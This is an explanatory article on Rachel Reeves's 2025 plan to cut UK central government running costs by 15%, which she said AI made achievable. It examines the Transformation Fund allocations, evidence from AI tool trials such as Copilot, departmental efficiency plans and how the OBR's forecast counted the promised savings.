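# Rachel Reeves's plan to use AI to cut the cost of UK government

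## What Reeves announced in March 2025

Rachel Reeves was Chancellor of the Exchequer, the UK's finance minister, from July 2024 to July 2026. On 26 March 2025, in her Spring Statement to Parliament on the economy and public finances, she set out a plan to reduce the cost of running central government. Departments would cut their administration budgets by 15% by 2030. A new £3.25bn Transformation Fund would pay up front for staff exits, technology and service reforms, in the hope of lowering spending later. Reeves also argued, mostly in interviews that week, that artificial intelligence (AI) had made the 15% cut achievable.

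A department's administration budget pays for running the department, not for the services it delivers, such as hospital wards and benefit payments. The BBC's *Reeves confirms 15% cut to Civil Service running costs* named human resources, policy advice, communications and office management as the likely targets.

### The gap in the forecast

Reeves had committed to two fiscal rules in autumn 2024. The "stability rule" requires tax receipts to cover day-to-day spending, meaning running costs and services but not investment, by 2029-30. The other rule concerns debt and leaves room to borrow for investment. The independent Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) produces the official forecasts that show whether the government is on course to meet the rules. The margin by which the forecast meets the stability rule is called headroom.

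In the autumn the OBR had forecast a small surplus of £9.9bn for 2029-30. By March the forecast, before any new policies, was for a deficit of £4.1bn, as Reeves told Parliament in her *Spring Statement 2025 speech* (2025). The Treasury's *Spring Statement 2025* (2025), published the same day, attributes about three quarters of the £14bn swing to higher interest on government debt.

A week later she told MPs, in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), that she could have waited until the autumn Budget to respond but wanted to show how seriously she took fiscal stability. In the Commons her Conservative opposite number, Mel Stride, taunted her that all of her headroom had gone, not just some of it. She replied that she had restored it in full, according to the record on Parallel Parliament (2025), a site that republishes debates. Her measures did return the forecast surplus for 2029-30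 to £9.9bn.

Reeves had promised no further tax rises in the Statement, so most of the repair to her margin came from lower spending. Changes to sickness and disability benefits would save £4.8bn, or £3.4bn after the cost of more employment support and of carrying out the changes. Day-to-day departmental spending in 2029-30 would be £6.1bn lower than she had planned in the autumn. Of that, £2.6bn was overseas aid money being moved to defence investment. She expected the remaining £3.5bn to come from making government "leaner", "more productive" and "more efficient". The efficiency drive therefore had a fiscal purpose from the start, because Reeves was counting on that £3.5bn, a quarter of the £14bn swing, to restore her margin in 2029-30.

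### The promises

The 15% cut applies only to administration budgets. Reeves valued it at £2bn in the speech, while the Treasury's document put savings on back-office functions at £2.2bn in 2029-30. Three months later, HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025), which set departments' budgets for the following years, specified real-terms cuts of at least 11% by 2028-29 and 16% by 2029-30, measured against administration budgets of £14.1bn in 2025-26. In cash terms, the planned total falls only to £12.6bn, because part of the saving comes from not raising budgets in line with inflation.

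Reeves credited the £3.5bn to the whole effort to make government leaner, which includes the £2.2bn administration cut, so adding the two figures would probably count some savings twice. The £3.5bn is a reduction against earlier plans. Day-to-day spending would still grow by an average of 1.2% a year above inflation, compared with 1.3% in the autumn plans.

Most of the savings come in 2029-30, the last year of the forecast and the year in which the stability rule is tested. The Treasury's table of policy decisions has a line for day-to-day spending that excludes the aid and defence changes. It shows extra costs of £1.03bn in 2026-27 and £495m in 2027-28, followed by savings of £525m in 2028-29 and £3.47bn in 2029-30.

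### Where the £3.25bn went

The Transformation Fund, by contrast, adds to spending early on. Reeves set aside £250m for 2025-26, £2bn for 2026-27 and £1bn for 2027-28, with nothing for later years, including 2029-30. She described it as money brought forward to reduce the cost of running government by the end of the forecast period.

She announced four allocations on the day:

- £150m for schemes that pay civil servants to leave voluntarily
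- £42m for three "Frontier AI Exemplars", projects in which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) would test and deploy AI in government work
- £25m for fostering, including the recruitment of 400 new foster households
- £8m for technology to spare probation officers some of their form-filling

AI thus initially received £42m of the £3,250m fund, or 1.3%. PublicTechnology (2025) counted an initial £50m for AI and other technology, which matches the exemplars plus the probation money and is 1.5% of the fund. AI's share was higher, at 19%, of the £225m Reeves had allocated by then across four items. But she allocated more than three times as much to exits as to AI, and left some £3bn, 93% of the fund, for later.

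The rest became public in June, when, as Dunton reported in *Cabinet Office gets £50m to boost civil service productivity* (2025), the Spending Review brought the first full breakdown. Adding up the Treasury's yearly figures gives these totals:

| Purpose | £m, 2025-26 to 2027-28 | Share of fund |
|---|---|---|
| Special educational needs reform | 760 | 23.4% |
| Children's social care, including fostering | 580 | 17.8% |
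| Devolved governments | 337 | 10.4% |
| DSIT's digital centre and cross-government digital work | 323 | 9.9% |
| Tax authority's customer services and IT | 298 | 9.2% |
| Asylum system | 200 | 6.2% |
| Civil service exit schemes | 143 | 4.4% |
| Shared services and finance systems | 117 | 3.6% |
| Probation technology | 108 | 3.3% |
| Adults with complex needs | 100 | 3.1% |
| Preventing homelessness | 87 | 2.7% |
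| Post Office | 86 | 2.6% |
| Civil service training and reform | 50 | 1.5% |
| Frontier AI Exemplars | 41 | 1.3% |
| Environment department's public bodies | 26 | 0.8% |

(Rounding takes the total slightly above £3.25bn. The exemplars, the exit schemes and the fostering money each come out a little lower than in March, possibly because the Treasury now showed the devolved governments' share on its own line.)

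About two fifths of the money went to children's services. The case for spending it there is that helping a family early may save the council from paying for a place in a children's home later. This is a reasonable way to save money, but it has little to do with AI.

Between 1.3% and 28% of the fund went to AI. The lower figure counts only the exemplars, the only spending labelled as AI. The upper figure, £913m, counts every line that is mainly about technology. The true share is probably well below 28%, since much of the technology money looks like ordinary IT. For instance, the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), was to use its £298m towards a target of handling at least 90% of customer contacts through digital self-service by 2029-30, up from about 70%. Some of that work may involve AI, but a better website would also count towards the target.

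### What Reeves herself said about AI

Reeves said little in the Spring Statement about using AI to cut the cost of government. AI appears twice in the government's published text of the speech, which leaves out party-political passages. The first mention is in her list of allocations, which includes "pioneering AI tools to modernise the state". The other concerns drones and AI-enabled equipment for the armed forces.

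Three days earlier, on Sunday 23 March, Reeves had argued on BBC television that cutting running costs by 15% was "more than possible" given advances in technology and AI. Computing's *AI and technology tasked with cutting civil service costs by 15%* also reported her saying that anyone running a business would think the same, and that government would use technology alongside people while "using more technology to do some of those jobs". She added that HMRC and the Department for Work and Pensions already used AI against fraud and error.

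She repeated the point to Sky News the same morning, saying she expected departments to find savings through better use of technology such as AI, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Reeves says UK to cut 10,000 civil service jobs ahead of key speech* (2025). She gave the 10,000 figure in answer to a question, and the Institute for Government, a think tank, pointed out that it was not a target.

This is a fairly loose claim that the cut is feasible. Reeves put no figure on AI's contribution in the speech, and neither the BBC nor Computing reported one from the interview. Her examples also do not quite fit the promise. Software that catches a fraudulent benefit claim or an underpaid tax bill saves the public money through lower benefit spending or higher tax receipts, but does not by itself reduce a department's administration budget. To do that, the department has to employ fewer people or buy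 less, and her only remark that touches on this is the one about technology doing some of the jobs.

Other ministers went further, or were at least more specific. Peter Kyle, then the science and technology secretary, suggested civil service numbers would "almost certainly" fall as departments took up AI, but he refused to set an overall figure for job cuts. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, wanted technology to help reshape what he called a "flabby" state. Pat McFadden, the Cabinet Office minister in charge of the 15% cut, talked about performance-related pay for senior officials and incentives for weak performers to leave.

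Much of what the press credited to Reeves comes from the Treasury's document, not her speech. The document describes the fund as seizing "the opportunities of digital technology" and AI, and the exemplars as a way to make government more efficient by reducing unnecessary bureaucracy. Computer Weekly's *Chancellor Rachel Reeves to use AI to catch wealthy tax dodgers* attributed the exemplars passage to the Chancellor. The plan in its headline, for HMRC to use AI and advanced analytics to find wealth hidden offshore, also comes from the Treasury. In her speech, Reeves spoke only of "cutting-edge technology" and more capacity to tackle tax avoidance.

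The trade press also disagreed about what the fund was for. Computing's *Reeves puts £3.25bn bet on public sector AI and tech* treated the entire sum as technology spending and inferred from her statement that AI would replace some civil servants, which is closer to what she had said on television than to anything in the speech. TechInformed also described the fund as investment in technology tools such as AI. Markson (2025), in *New £3.25bn transformation fund to cover voluntary exits and digital reform*, described the March allocations more accurately, putting the £150m for exits in the first sentence. That article appeared in Civil Service World, whose readers had more reason to worry about redundancy.

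### From the Spending Review to Reeves's departure

By June 2025 Reeves was talking about AI differently. The Independent reported her hopes that AI developed in the UK could "solve the daunting challenges" facing the country, along with £2bn for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the government had published in January. This was far more than the exemplars received, but much of it had little to do with office costs. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the £2bn included £240m for the AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, up to £500m for a Sovereign AI Unit, and a twentyfold expansion of computing power for researchers. DSIT also received £1.2bn for digital work across departments. This may include the £323m from the Transformation Fund, so adding the two could count the same money twice.

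Reeves remained Chancellor until 20 July 2026, when John Healey, a former defence secretary, replaced her in Andy Burnham's new Labour administration. The Prime Minister's Office's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) recorded that she had left the government. Investment Week's *John Healey named Chancellor of the Exchequer in ‘surprise’ appointment* (2026) was among the reports that described Healey's appointment as unexpected. Also on 20 July, Louise Haigh became Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster and Minister for the Cabinet Office, the role McFadden had held when he launched the 15% cut, which was still more than three years from its deadline.

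## How AI is supposed to lower the cost of government

To cut its budget with AI, a department has to buy or build a tool that shortens some task by more than the time staff spend checking its output. The minutes saved then have to add up to time that a manager can use. Finally, the department has to stop paying for something, such as a post, overtime, an agency worker or a contract. Until it does, it spends more than before, because it is paying for the tool as well as the staff.

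Most of the published evidence on AI in UK government is about whether tools save time. There is much less evidence on whether the time saved reduces spending, which Reeves's 15% cut depends on.

### Where the savings can get lost

Old computer systems are often the first problem. DSIT's *State of digital government review* (2025) put them at 28% of central government's systems in 2024, up from 26% a year earlier. People can apply for Pension Credit online, for example, but case workers then retype the details into several old systems. An AI tool that reads the application in a second will not save much if staff still have to retype it. Old systems also use up the money for new ones. DSIT found that bodies such as the Department for Work and Pensions and NHS England spend 70-85% of their technology budgets on upkeep.

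Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found in 2025 that 21 of the 72 highest-risk old systems had no funding for an upgrade, according to the IET's *UK plans for AI powered civil service risk collapse*. It also found that 70% of government bodies had trouble recruiting and keeping staff with AI skills. In May 2026 DSIT told the committee that it could not rank old systems across government by priority. The 2024 data was incomplete and out of date, and the severity ratings matched actual inefficiency poorly, according to Beyond the Vote's summary of the reply, *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). DSIT therefore did not know which replacements would save the most staff time.

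An AI tool working from incomplete records will give unreliable answers, and someone has to catch the mistakes. DSIT surveyed public sector leaders for its review, and only 27% thought their data infrastructure gave them a comprehensive view of their operations.

Even when a tool frees up time, a department can count the benefit without cutting its budget. The UK government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026), guidance for officials who have to justify technology spending, recommends valuing saved hours at average salaries. It treats cutting posts as something for "extreme cases", such as a chatbot that allows a call centre to close. This is reasonable economics, since an hour of a probation officer's time is worth something whether or not the Treasury recovers any money. But a business case can then show a large benefit while the department spends as much as before. The Treasury's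 definition of efficiency, restated in its *2025-26 departmental efficiency and savings performance* (2026), also includes getting more output for the same money.

Cash savings are easiest to find where one task makes up a whole job or contract. The UK government says Citizens Advice Scotland used an AI system to cut the annual cost of an enquiry service from £500,000 to under £30,000. But it moved the advisers to front-line work, so it presumably still pays some of that cost. Contractors are another obvious target, because a digital contractor costs about three times as much as a permanent employee.

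### The tools

The best-known of the government's own tools is Humphrey, a set of AI programs for civil servants launched in January 2025 to speed up Whitehall's work and reduce spending on consultants. Redbox summarised policy papers and helped officials prepare briefings, Parlex searched decades of parliamentary debates, Consult analyses responses to public consultations, and Minute takes meeting notes. ITPro's *Government’s ‘Humphrey’ AI tool helps local authorities cut costs* reported early tests in which Minute saved officials an hour of administration for every one-hour meeting. A saving that large is possible only if someone would otherwise have spent an hour writing up the meeting.

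By May 2026 DSIT had closed Redbox, Parlex, Caddy (a chatbot for Citizens Advice advisers) and Medguard (a support tool for pharmacists). Ian Murray, the digital government minister, said the pilots had shown that AI could make offices more efficient, but that newer, widely available products had overtaken several of them. DSIT kept Consult and Extract, a tool that digitises old planning documents, and called replacing outdated systems its "most urgent task", according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026).

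Closing a pilot is not improper, but it points to a cost that is easy to forget. A department that builds its own tool pays to develop and maintain it, and may have only a year or two before a commercial product does the job better. If it then switches, it pays licence fees instead.

The three Frontier AI Exemplars are harder to assess because the Treasury describes their purpose too generally for anyone to estimate the savings.

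The figures are better for probation, where Justice Transcribe, a Ministry of Justice tool, replaces manual note-taking in meetings between officers and offenders. Between October 2025 and February 2026 it summarised more than 150,000 meetings and saved over 25,000 hours, according to Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service*. That is about ten minutes a meeting. At the same monthly rate, it would save about 60,000 hours a year, roughly the working time of 37 full-time staff.

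The National Audit Office's *Productivity improvement*, published in October 2026, presents the tool as an example of how the public sector could become more productive. The tool's stated aim is to let probation officers concentrate on the person in front of them. If they use the ten minutes it saves that way, the public gets better probation supervision, but the ministry's pay bill stays the same.

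### What the Copilot trials measured

In a trial in late 2024, some 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant built into office programs such as Word and Outlook, and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, the figure that ministers and officials quote most often. The Government Digital Service (GDS), the part of DSIT that ran the trial, found similar results across grades and professions. Over 70% of users said they spent less time searching for information and doing mundane tasks. According to Microsoft, which sells Copilot, Peter Kyle presented the findings at a London conference in June 2025 as proof that AI was "a present reality".

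The 26-minute figure is weak evidence because users estimated it themselves. They had to guess how long a task would have taken without the tool, and they may have forgotten the time they spent correcting drafts. GDS had no independent measure of whether they produced more work.

The Department for Business and Trade gave out 1,000 Copilot licences to test whether the tool would make the department more productive. It asked users for their views and compared how people performed set tasks with and without Copilot. Copilot users summarised reports and wrote emails a little faster and somewhat better. They made presentation slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse. They were slower and less accurate at analysing data in Excel. Most users liked Copilot, but the department found no robust evidence that the time savings had improved its productivity.

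These results are compatible. Copilot probably saved time on routine writing, and a survey of people who mostly do routine writing would show that. Research outside government also suggests the gain depends on the task and the worker. In one study cited in the government's guidance, people using ChatGPT took 17 minutes to draft a business document, against 27 minutes without it. In another, customer service agents with an AI tool handled 14% more enquiries an hour, with a gain of 34% for the least skilled and almost none for the most skilled.

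Both Copilot trials tested the software of late 2024, and AI models have improved greatly since then, so the trials are a poor guide to what the tools can do now. It is still hard, however, to turn saved staff time into cash savings.

### From 26 minutes to a budget

Suppose a department gives Copilot to 1,000 staff. The 26 minutes comes from the cross-government trial. Everything else here is an assumption, chosen for round numbers:

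- Each person works 220 days a year and 7.4 hours a day.
- Each person costs £50,000 a year, including pension and employer's national insurance.
- A licence costs £20 a month, or £240 a year.
- Training, technical support and redundancy payments cost nothing.

Each employee saves 95 hours a year, or 5.9% of working time. At £50,000 per employee, that time is worth about £2,930. After the cost of the licence, the saving is £2,690 per employee, or £2.7m for the department, which is the sort of figure that appears in a business case.

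The effect on the department's spending is different, and depends on how many posts it removes:

| Posts cut | Pay saved | Licences | Change in annual spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | £240,000 | £240,000 more |
| 5 | £250,000 | £240,000 | £10,000 less |
| 20 | £1,000,000 | £240,000 | £760,000 less |
| 58 (all the time saved) | £2,900,000 | £240,000 | £2,660,000 less |

The licence is a fairly small obstacle. Cutting five posts in a thousand would pay for it, and staff would free enough time for that if they each really saved two minutes a day. Turning the 26 minutes into job cuts is harder, because the time is saved in small amounts by 1,000 people in different jobs. To remove 20 posts, managers have to reorganise the work so that the remaining 980 people can absorb it. If the department also pays £50,000 to each person who leaves, the £1m total cancels out the first year's saving.

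A 5.9% time saving would deliver well under half of Reeves's target of a 15% cut, even if the whole administration budget went on pay and all the time saved were turned into job cuts. The rest would have to come from much better AI tools or from savings unrelated to AI.

### The £45bn estimate

Ministers had a far larger figure in mind, which Kyle called a "jackpot". The same DSIT review, published two months before the Spring Statement, estimated that full digitisation could bring over £45bn a year in savings and productivity benefits across the whole public sector, or 4-7% of its spending.

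The review itself gave little explanation. A Lords answer in April 2025, republished in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025), divided the total into £36bn from automating routine tasks, £4bn from moving services online and £6bn from reducing fraud. (These add up to £46bn, presumably because of rounding.)

According to Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target*, a ministerial letter to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee explained that officials had estimated the savings by scaling up an earlier analysis of central government, the NHS and the police to the entire public sector. The £36bn was the cautious end of their range, which went up to £72bn. They set no date for achieving the savings and had yet to work out what achieving them would cost.

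It is unclear how much of the saving depends on AI. At most, AI accounts for the £36bn from automation and some of the fraud savings, but the £36bn also includes savings from simplifying processes, which may not need AI. Richard Pope, a consultant and former civil servant, told the committee that AI had become "synonymous with savings" but that ordinary digital services and better design could also produce them.

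The government has been even vaguer about the cashable share. The April answer called it "sizable" without giving a number. When a peer asked for the split, ministers replied in May that the estimate covered both cashable and non-cashable benefits and was meant to show the "value at stake", according to Parallel Parliament. The Treasury did not include the £45bn in the Spending Review. Asked why, Darren Jones, then the minister in charge of public spending, described the figure as a long-term estimate, in an answer republished in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025).

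Laura Gilbert, formerly the government's head of AI, told MPs the method was "perfectly good" but also "a guess", because what it estimates is so difficult to measure. She thought some gains would come easily, without changes to old systems, followed by many small ones that might not justify the effort.

Nick Davies of the Institute for Government was more sceptical. He told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Digital centre of Government*, 2025) that most government spending goes on salaries or infrastructure, so saving £45bn in cash would require serious cuts to headcount or investment. He thought £45bn of better services for the same money was more achievable. Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, said at the same session that DSIT had told them the method assumed that all routine tasks would be automated. Davies replied that he did not know what a routine task was, and was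 not sure the government did either. He suggested that working wi-fi and laptops that start promptly would often save more in the short term.

The committee reported in June 2026. *Rewiring the state* (2026), Beyond the Vote's summary of the committee's findings, lists hype as one of four barriers to digital government and gives the unsupported £45bn figure as the example.

Davies's distinction between cash and better services seems right, and the government's newer figures for the civil service support it. GDS used a language model to read 200,000 civil service job descriptions and score over 1.5 million tasks for how far current AI could automate or assist them. GDS estimated the potential benefit at £6.3bn a year, of which only £1.1bn (about 17%) was cost reductions and the other £5.2bn was productivity gains.

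The £6.3bn figure is ambitious because it equals about 30% of the salary bill implied by GDS's percentages, roughly five times the share of time that Copilot users reported saving. GDS also equates the £5.2bn with 5.2 million working hours, which would value civil servants' time at £1,000 an hour, so the number of hours must be wrong.

### What departments have promised

The plans that departments published alongside the Spending Review are more useful than the £45bn figure because they have dates and named owners. In the UK government's *Departmental Efficiency Plans* (2025), departments promised gains of £13.8bn a year by 2028-29, after subtracting the investment needed to achieve them. This equals 4.0% of the day-to-day budgets covered.

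Nearly two thirds of that, £8.95bn, is from the NHS productivity plan. The plan relies on better records and software, but also on changes to surgery schedules and less use of agency staff. It has no separate figure for technology. The NHS will reinvest the gains, so they will not reduce its budget.

Several other departments gave figures for work that includes AI or digital tools:

| Department | Planned source of gains | £m in 2028-29 | Department's total, £m |
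|---|---|---|---|
| Home Office | Restructuring and workforce changes, including automation and AI | 380 | 533 |
| Justice | Digital reform, including AI | 121 | 356 |
| Housing and local government | Workforce and digital reform, including AI | 45 | 50 |
| Education | Corporate changes, including AI and digital tools | 28 | 248 |
| Defence | Digital reform | 11 | 905 |
| Culture, media and sport | Digital reform | 9 | 52 |
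| Foreign Office | Digital reform | 7 | 85 |

These lines total £601m, or 27% of the seven departments' gains, but AI's share must be much smaller. The Home Office line includes reorganising teams and controlling recruitment, and the Ministry of Justice counts services it is bringing in-house. The Ministry of Defence expects £11m from digital reform and £334m from having bought back military housing it used to rent.

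The housing ministry is one of the few to give an estimate for AI alone. It expects AI to save 500,000 staff hours a year by taking notes, checking for errors and helping with similar tasks. On the assumptions used above for Copilot, that equals the working time of about 307 people and is worth £15m, a third of the £45m listed for the ministry in the table. The ministry would save that money only if it employed fewer people or paid for less outside help.

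DSIT judged the digital and AI plans credible taken together, provided departments kept investing. Davies welcomed their publication but complained that they were vague about which projects would produce which savings. By his count, about three quarters of the plans mention AI.

HMRC promised the largest savings relative to its budget, at £773m a year by 2028-29, or 13.1%, up from £139m in 2026-27. Its move to digital self-service is probably an important part of this. A senior official told DSIT's reviewers that HMRC still handled 37 million calls and 17 million letters a year. An illustrative calculation in the government's guidance puts the cost of an online transaction at 25p, a phone call at £4 and a letter at £8. At those prices, moving every call and letter online would save about £270m a year, or 35% of the promised savings. HMRC's real costs per contact may be higher, but it will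 probably need large savings elsewhere too.

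## How the official forecast counted the savings

Departments published their efficiency plans in June 2025, three months after Reeves had used lower departmental spending to restore her headroom. Publishing the plans afterwards made no difference to the forecast, because the OBR needs to know how much the Treasury will let departments spend. The Treasury can lower that figure before anyone has worked out how to do the same work for less.

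### How a promise enters the forecast

The Treasury sets cash spending limits for each of 19 departments in periodic spending reviews. These limits cover a little over 40% of public spending. In March 2025, the limits for individual departments ran only to the end of 2025-26. For later years, the Treasury gave the OBR only two totals, one for day-to-day spending and one for investment (OBR, *Economic and fiscal outlook*, March 2025).

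The OBR makes its own estimate of how far departments will spend above or below the Treasury's limits, using evidence such as how quickly they are spending and how much they are claiming from the Treasury's reserve. By the ninth month of 2024-25, for example, departments had spent 74% of the year's day-to-day limit, compared with a long-run average of 75%. The OBR expected them to finish the year £5.7bn under the limit and assumed an underspend of 1.3% for 2025-26.

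If the Treasury lowers its total for departmental spending in a future year by £1bn and says that departments will become more efficient, the OBR takes £1bn off its spending forecast unless it expects departments to overspend the new total. That reduction raises headroom by about the same amount. The forecast improves by the same amount whether the £1bn comes from AI, redundancies or worse services. An AI tool that saves £1bn of staff time does not improve the forecast if the Treasury leaves the total unchanged.

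This is a defensible way to forecast spending, because a department that fails to become more efficient still has a cash limit and can keep to it by doing less. The danger is that ministers raise the limit instead, as they had only months earlier. At the time of the March 2024 Budget, claims on the reserve for day-to-day spending came to 302% of the money in it. That autumn Reeves reset the previous government's plans to recognise what *Spring Statement 2025* calls a £22bn forecast overspend.

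### What was in the March 2025 package

The OBR broke down the effect of policy on day-to-day departmental spending as follows. Positive numbers are extra spending compared with its October 2024 forecast.

| £bn | 2025-26 | 2026-27 | 2027-28 | 2028-29 | 2029-30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseas aid | -0.2 | -2.6 | -2.8 | -3.0 | -3.2 |
| Defence | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Transformation Fund | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
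| Employment support | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Use of the reserve | -0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Other specified announcements | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Other unspecified announcements | -0.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 | -0.3 | -3.1 |
| **Total effect of policy** | **0.9** | **1.7** | **0.6** | **-1.2** | **-3.6** |

(Rounding means that some columns do not add up exactly.)

The OBR's figures for the Transformation Fund are slightly lower than the Treasury's, which show £2bn in 2026-27. The OBR explains in a footnote that £0.2bn of that year's money counts as Scottish Government spending, which it records outside departmental limits. The same treatment probably explains why the following year's £1bn appears as £0.9bn. There is no separate line for the savings the fund is supposed to produce. If they are in the forecast at all, they are in the lower total for 2029-30.

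That total is £3.6bn lower. The £3.5bn that Reeves expected from leaner government is a different sum. It leaves out aid and defence, and the Treasury lists the new money for employment support, benefit administration and tax collection separately. The OBR's £3.6bn is the net figure after including all of these.

Combining the Treasury's lines in the same way gives a reduction of £4.6bn, which leaves a gap of £1bn. Two accounting differences probably explain most of it. The OBR counts Home Office spending funded by higher visa and passport fees as extra spending, whereas the Treasury deducts the fees. The OBR also leaves out the Scottish Government's share of the changes.

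The closest match to Reeves's £3.5bn is the £3.1bn of "other unspecified announcements" in the OBR's table. The two lines follow much the same path from year to year and never differ by more than about £0.4bn. The savings that Reeves presented to Parliament as the result of a leaner and more productive state are therefore most likely the ones the OBR lists with no policy attached.

The Treasury had named a source for some of the £3.5bn. The administration cut could supply £2.2bn, leaving about £1.3bn to come from elsewhere.

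The £3.1bn is 31% of the £9.9bn headroom. Without those savings, and with everything else unchanged, Reeves's headroom would have been £6.8bn. She would still have met the stability rule, but she could not have told the Commons that she had restored her headroom in full.

Almost all of this reduction falls in 2029-30. No department had an overall day-to-day budget for that year, and the Spending Review in June was not due to set any. The OBR kept its October assumption about underspending for every year from 2025-26, so the whole reduction went into the forecast. It could have assumed instead that departments would overspend the lower total for 2029-30.

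The OBR pointed out that the package as a whole was "backloaded", with material reductions in borrowing only in the final years. It considered this fairly typical of past attempts to reduce borrowing, and said one likely reason was that fiscal rules often apply to the later years of a forecast.

### How the OBR treated other savings

The OBR scrutinises tax and welfare measures much more closely. The government sends it a draft estimate of what each measure will cost or raise. The OBR challenges the method, then decides whether to certify the result as "reasonable and central".

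The Spring Statement's tax-collection measures were to raise £1.0bn in 2029-30, of which about £0.6bn would come from passing more tax debts to private collection agencies. The estimate starts from the agencies' current recovery rates and makes an allowance for diminishing returns that rises to 50% by 2029-30, because the remaining debts will be harder to collect.

For new HMRC staff, the OBR started from the revenue that each additional employee had raised under earlier measures. It then applied a reduction that reaches 75% for debt staff and 50% for compliance staff by 2029-30, which left £150m from the debt staff and £95m from the compliance staff. As a result, the revenue from 600 debt staff in the Treasury's table falls from £425m in 2026-27 to £145m in 2029-30. The OBR also asked the Treasury to confirm that HMRC would have enough money for its existing compliance work, since otherwise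 the new staff might only replace revenue lost elsewhere.

The OBR was similarly careful with disability benefits. A stricter test for personal independence payment, the main disability benefit for working-age adults, would save £7.9bn in 2029-30 if nobody changed their behaviour. The OBR halved the saving because claimants would have a strong incentive to meet the new test, and assessors must use judgement. For a smaller measure, it compared how many health professionals the Department for Work and Pensions would need to hire each month with how many it had hired in the past.

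An equivalent estimate for AI would have to show how much of the staff time saved would lead to lower spending. The OBR made no such estimate. Its costings of the Spring Statement's main measures and its forecast of departmental spending include no figure for savings from AI. The HMRC estimate has no separate allowance for AI either, even though the Treasury had promised to use AI to find wealth hidden offshore.

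The OBR could forecast spending from the Treasury's total, so it did not need to decide whether the AI savings were real. Its forecast is therefore not independent support for Reeves's claim that AI made the 15% cut achievable.

AI could also have improved the forecast by making the whole economy more productive. The OBR includes such an effect when credible evidence suggests that a policy will make a significant, additional and lasting difference to what the economy can produce. Reeves's planning reforms met that standard, so the OBR raised its forecast of potential output in 2029-30 by 0.2%. Its account of the package's economic effects includes no similar boost from AI in government.

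### The pressure on budgets after 2025-26

The OBR tested whether the spending totals looked tight. It assumed that spending on the NHS in England would grow by 3.6% a year and defence by 1.3% above inflation, that core schools funding would keep pace with inflation for each pupil, and that aid would fall as planned. It then calculated what was left for everything else, which makes up just under a third of day-to-day departmental spending.

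The plans implied a real-terms cut of 0.8% a year from 2026-27 for "unprotected" services. Avoiding it would take another £5.3bn in 2029-30. The unspecified £3.1bn reduction is more than half of that, so a good part of the squeeze comes from counting on efficiency savings. The outlook was still slightly better than in October 2024, when the plans implied cuts of 1.1% a year, because the reduction in aid freed money for other departments.

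On the Treasury's indicative assumptions, central government employment, which includes the NHS, grows by between 0.8% and 1.2% a year after 2025-26, faster than private sector employment. The pay bill rises from £198bn in 2025-26 to £226bn in 2029-30. The civil service could still shrink, as Reeves has suggested, even as total central government employment grows. The OBR also assumed that pay would keep the same share of day-to-day spending, so its forecast could not show a general shift of money from staff to software.

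In their efficiency plans, departments promised gains of £13.8bn a year by 2028-29, but the unspecified reduction in that year's spending was only £0.3bn. Most of the gains must therefore go towards rising costs, higher demand or better services. The UK government has also committed to expecting efficiency gains of at least 1% from every department in all future years. That is about £5bn a year on day-to-day spending of roughly £500bn, but forecast spending will fall only by as much as the Treasury lowers its spending totals.

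### Later forecasts

The savings had helped to restore the headroom, but by the November edition of the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025), the headroom for 2029-30 had shrunk from £10bn to £4bn before any new policies. Spending by local authorities and on welfare and debt interest was higher than the OBR had expected in March. Reeves then raised taxes by £26bn and increased spending by £11bn, which took the headroom to £22bn.

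Much of the extra spending came from the government's decision that summer to reverse its welfare cuts. The OBR had examined those cuts in far more detail than the departmental savings, but careful costing did not guarantee that ministers would keep them.

To put the margin in perspective, the OBR also noted that its forecasts for the fourth year ahead, before new policies, change by an average of £21bn from one Budget or Spring Statement to the next. An efficiency saving of £3.1bn would be hard to detect among revisions of that size.

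The OBR's March 2026 *Economic and fiscal outlook* did not assess the government against its fiscal rules, because the government had decided that the OBR should do so only once a year, at the Budget. The report warned of pressure on spending in areas including defence, education and welfare.

The OBR's October *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published with Healey's first Budget, puts the margin at £15bn. The test year is still 2029-30, the year in which Reeves had concentrated her savings, and £3.1bn would be about a fifth of the new margin. The OBR names higher inflation, public sector pay and policy ambitions such as defence as significant pressures on departmental spending. *Public service spending* (Snape, 2026), written for the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a think tank, notes that this spending was already growing more slowly.

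Departments' spending limits are set in cash, so higher inflation reduces what they can buy. The OBR now expects consumer prices to rise by 3.5% in 2027, up from the 2% it forecast in March 2026. If departments' costs rose by the same extra 1.5 percentage points, they would need about £7.7bn more to buy what they had planned for 2027-28, based on the March 2025 spending total. That is more than twice the £3.1bn, and unless the Treasury raises the limits, departments would have to find it on top of the savings they have promised.

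## Objections to the cuts and the results so far

Critics doubted from the first week that cuts to administration budgets could free up the money Reeves needed. These budgets pay for head-office staff, offices, software and outside help, but they are a small part of public spending.

### The arithmetic of the 15% target

The Treasury expected the cut to save £2.2bn, which is 15% of about £14.7bn. The Spending Review's baseline is slightly lower, at £14.1bn, probably because of inflation. Judging by the Treasury's percentages, a £14.1bn budget would need to rise to about £15.0bn by 2029-30 to keep pace with prices. The Treasury plans to provide £2.4bn less than that, of which £1.5bn is a cut in cash and £0.9bn is inflation.

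Reeves raised the target to 16% in the Spending Review and left the steepest cut until last. Administration budgets fall by an average of 3.8% a year over the first three years, then by a further five percentage points in 2029-30, or 5.6% of what remains. Worlidge called that last step "perhaps implausible" in *Rachel Reeves’ spending review aims for a smaller, more efficient civil service*, written for the Institute for Government. He accepted that there can be good reasons for making savings late, since they build up over time.

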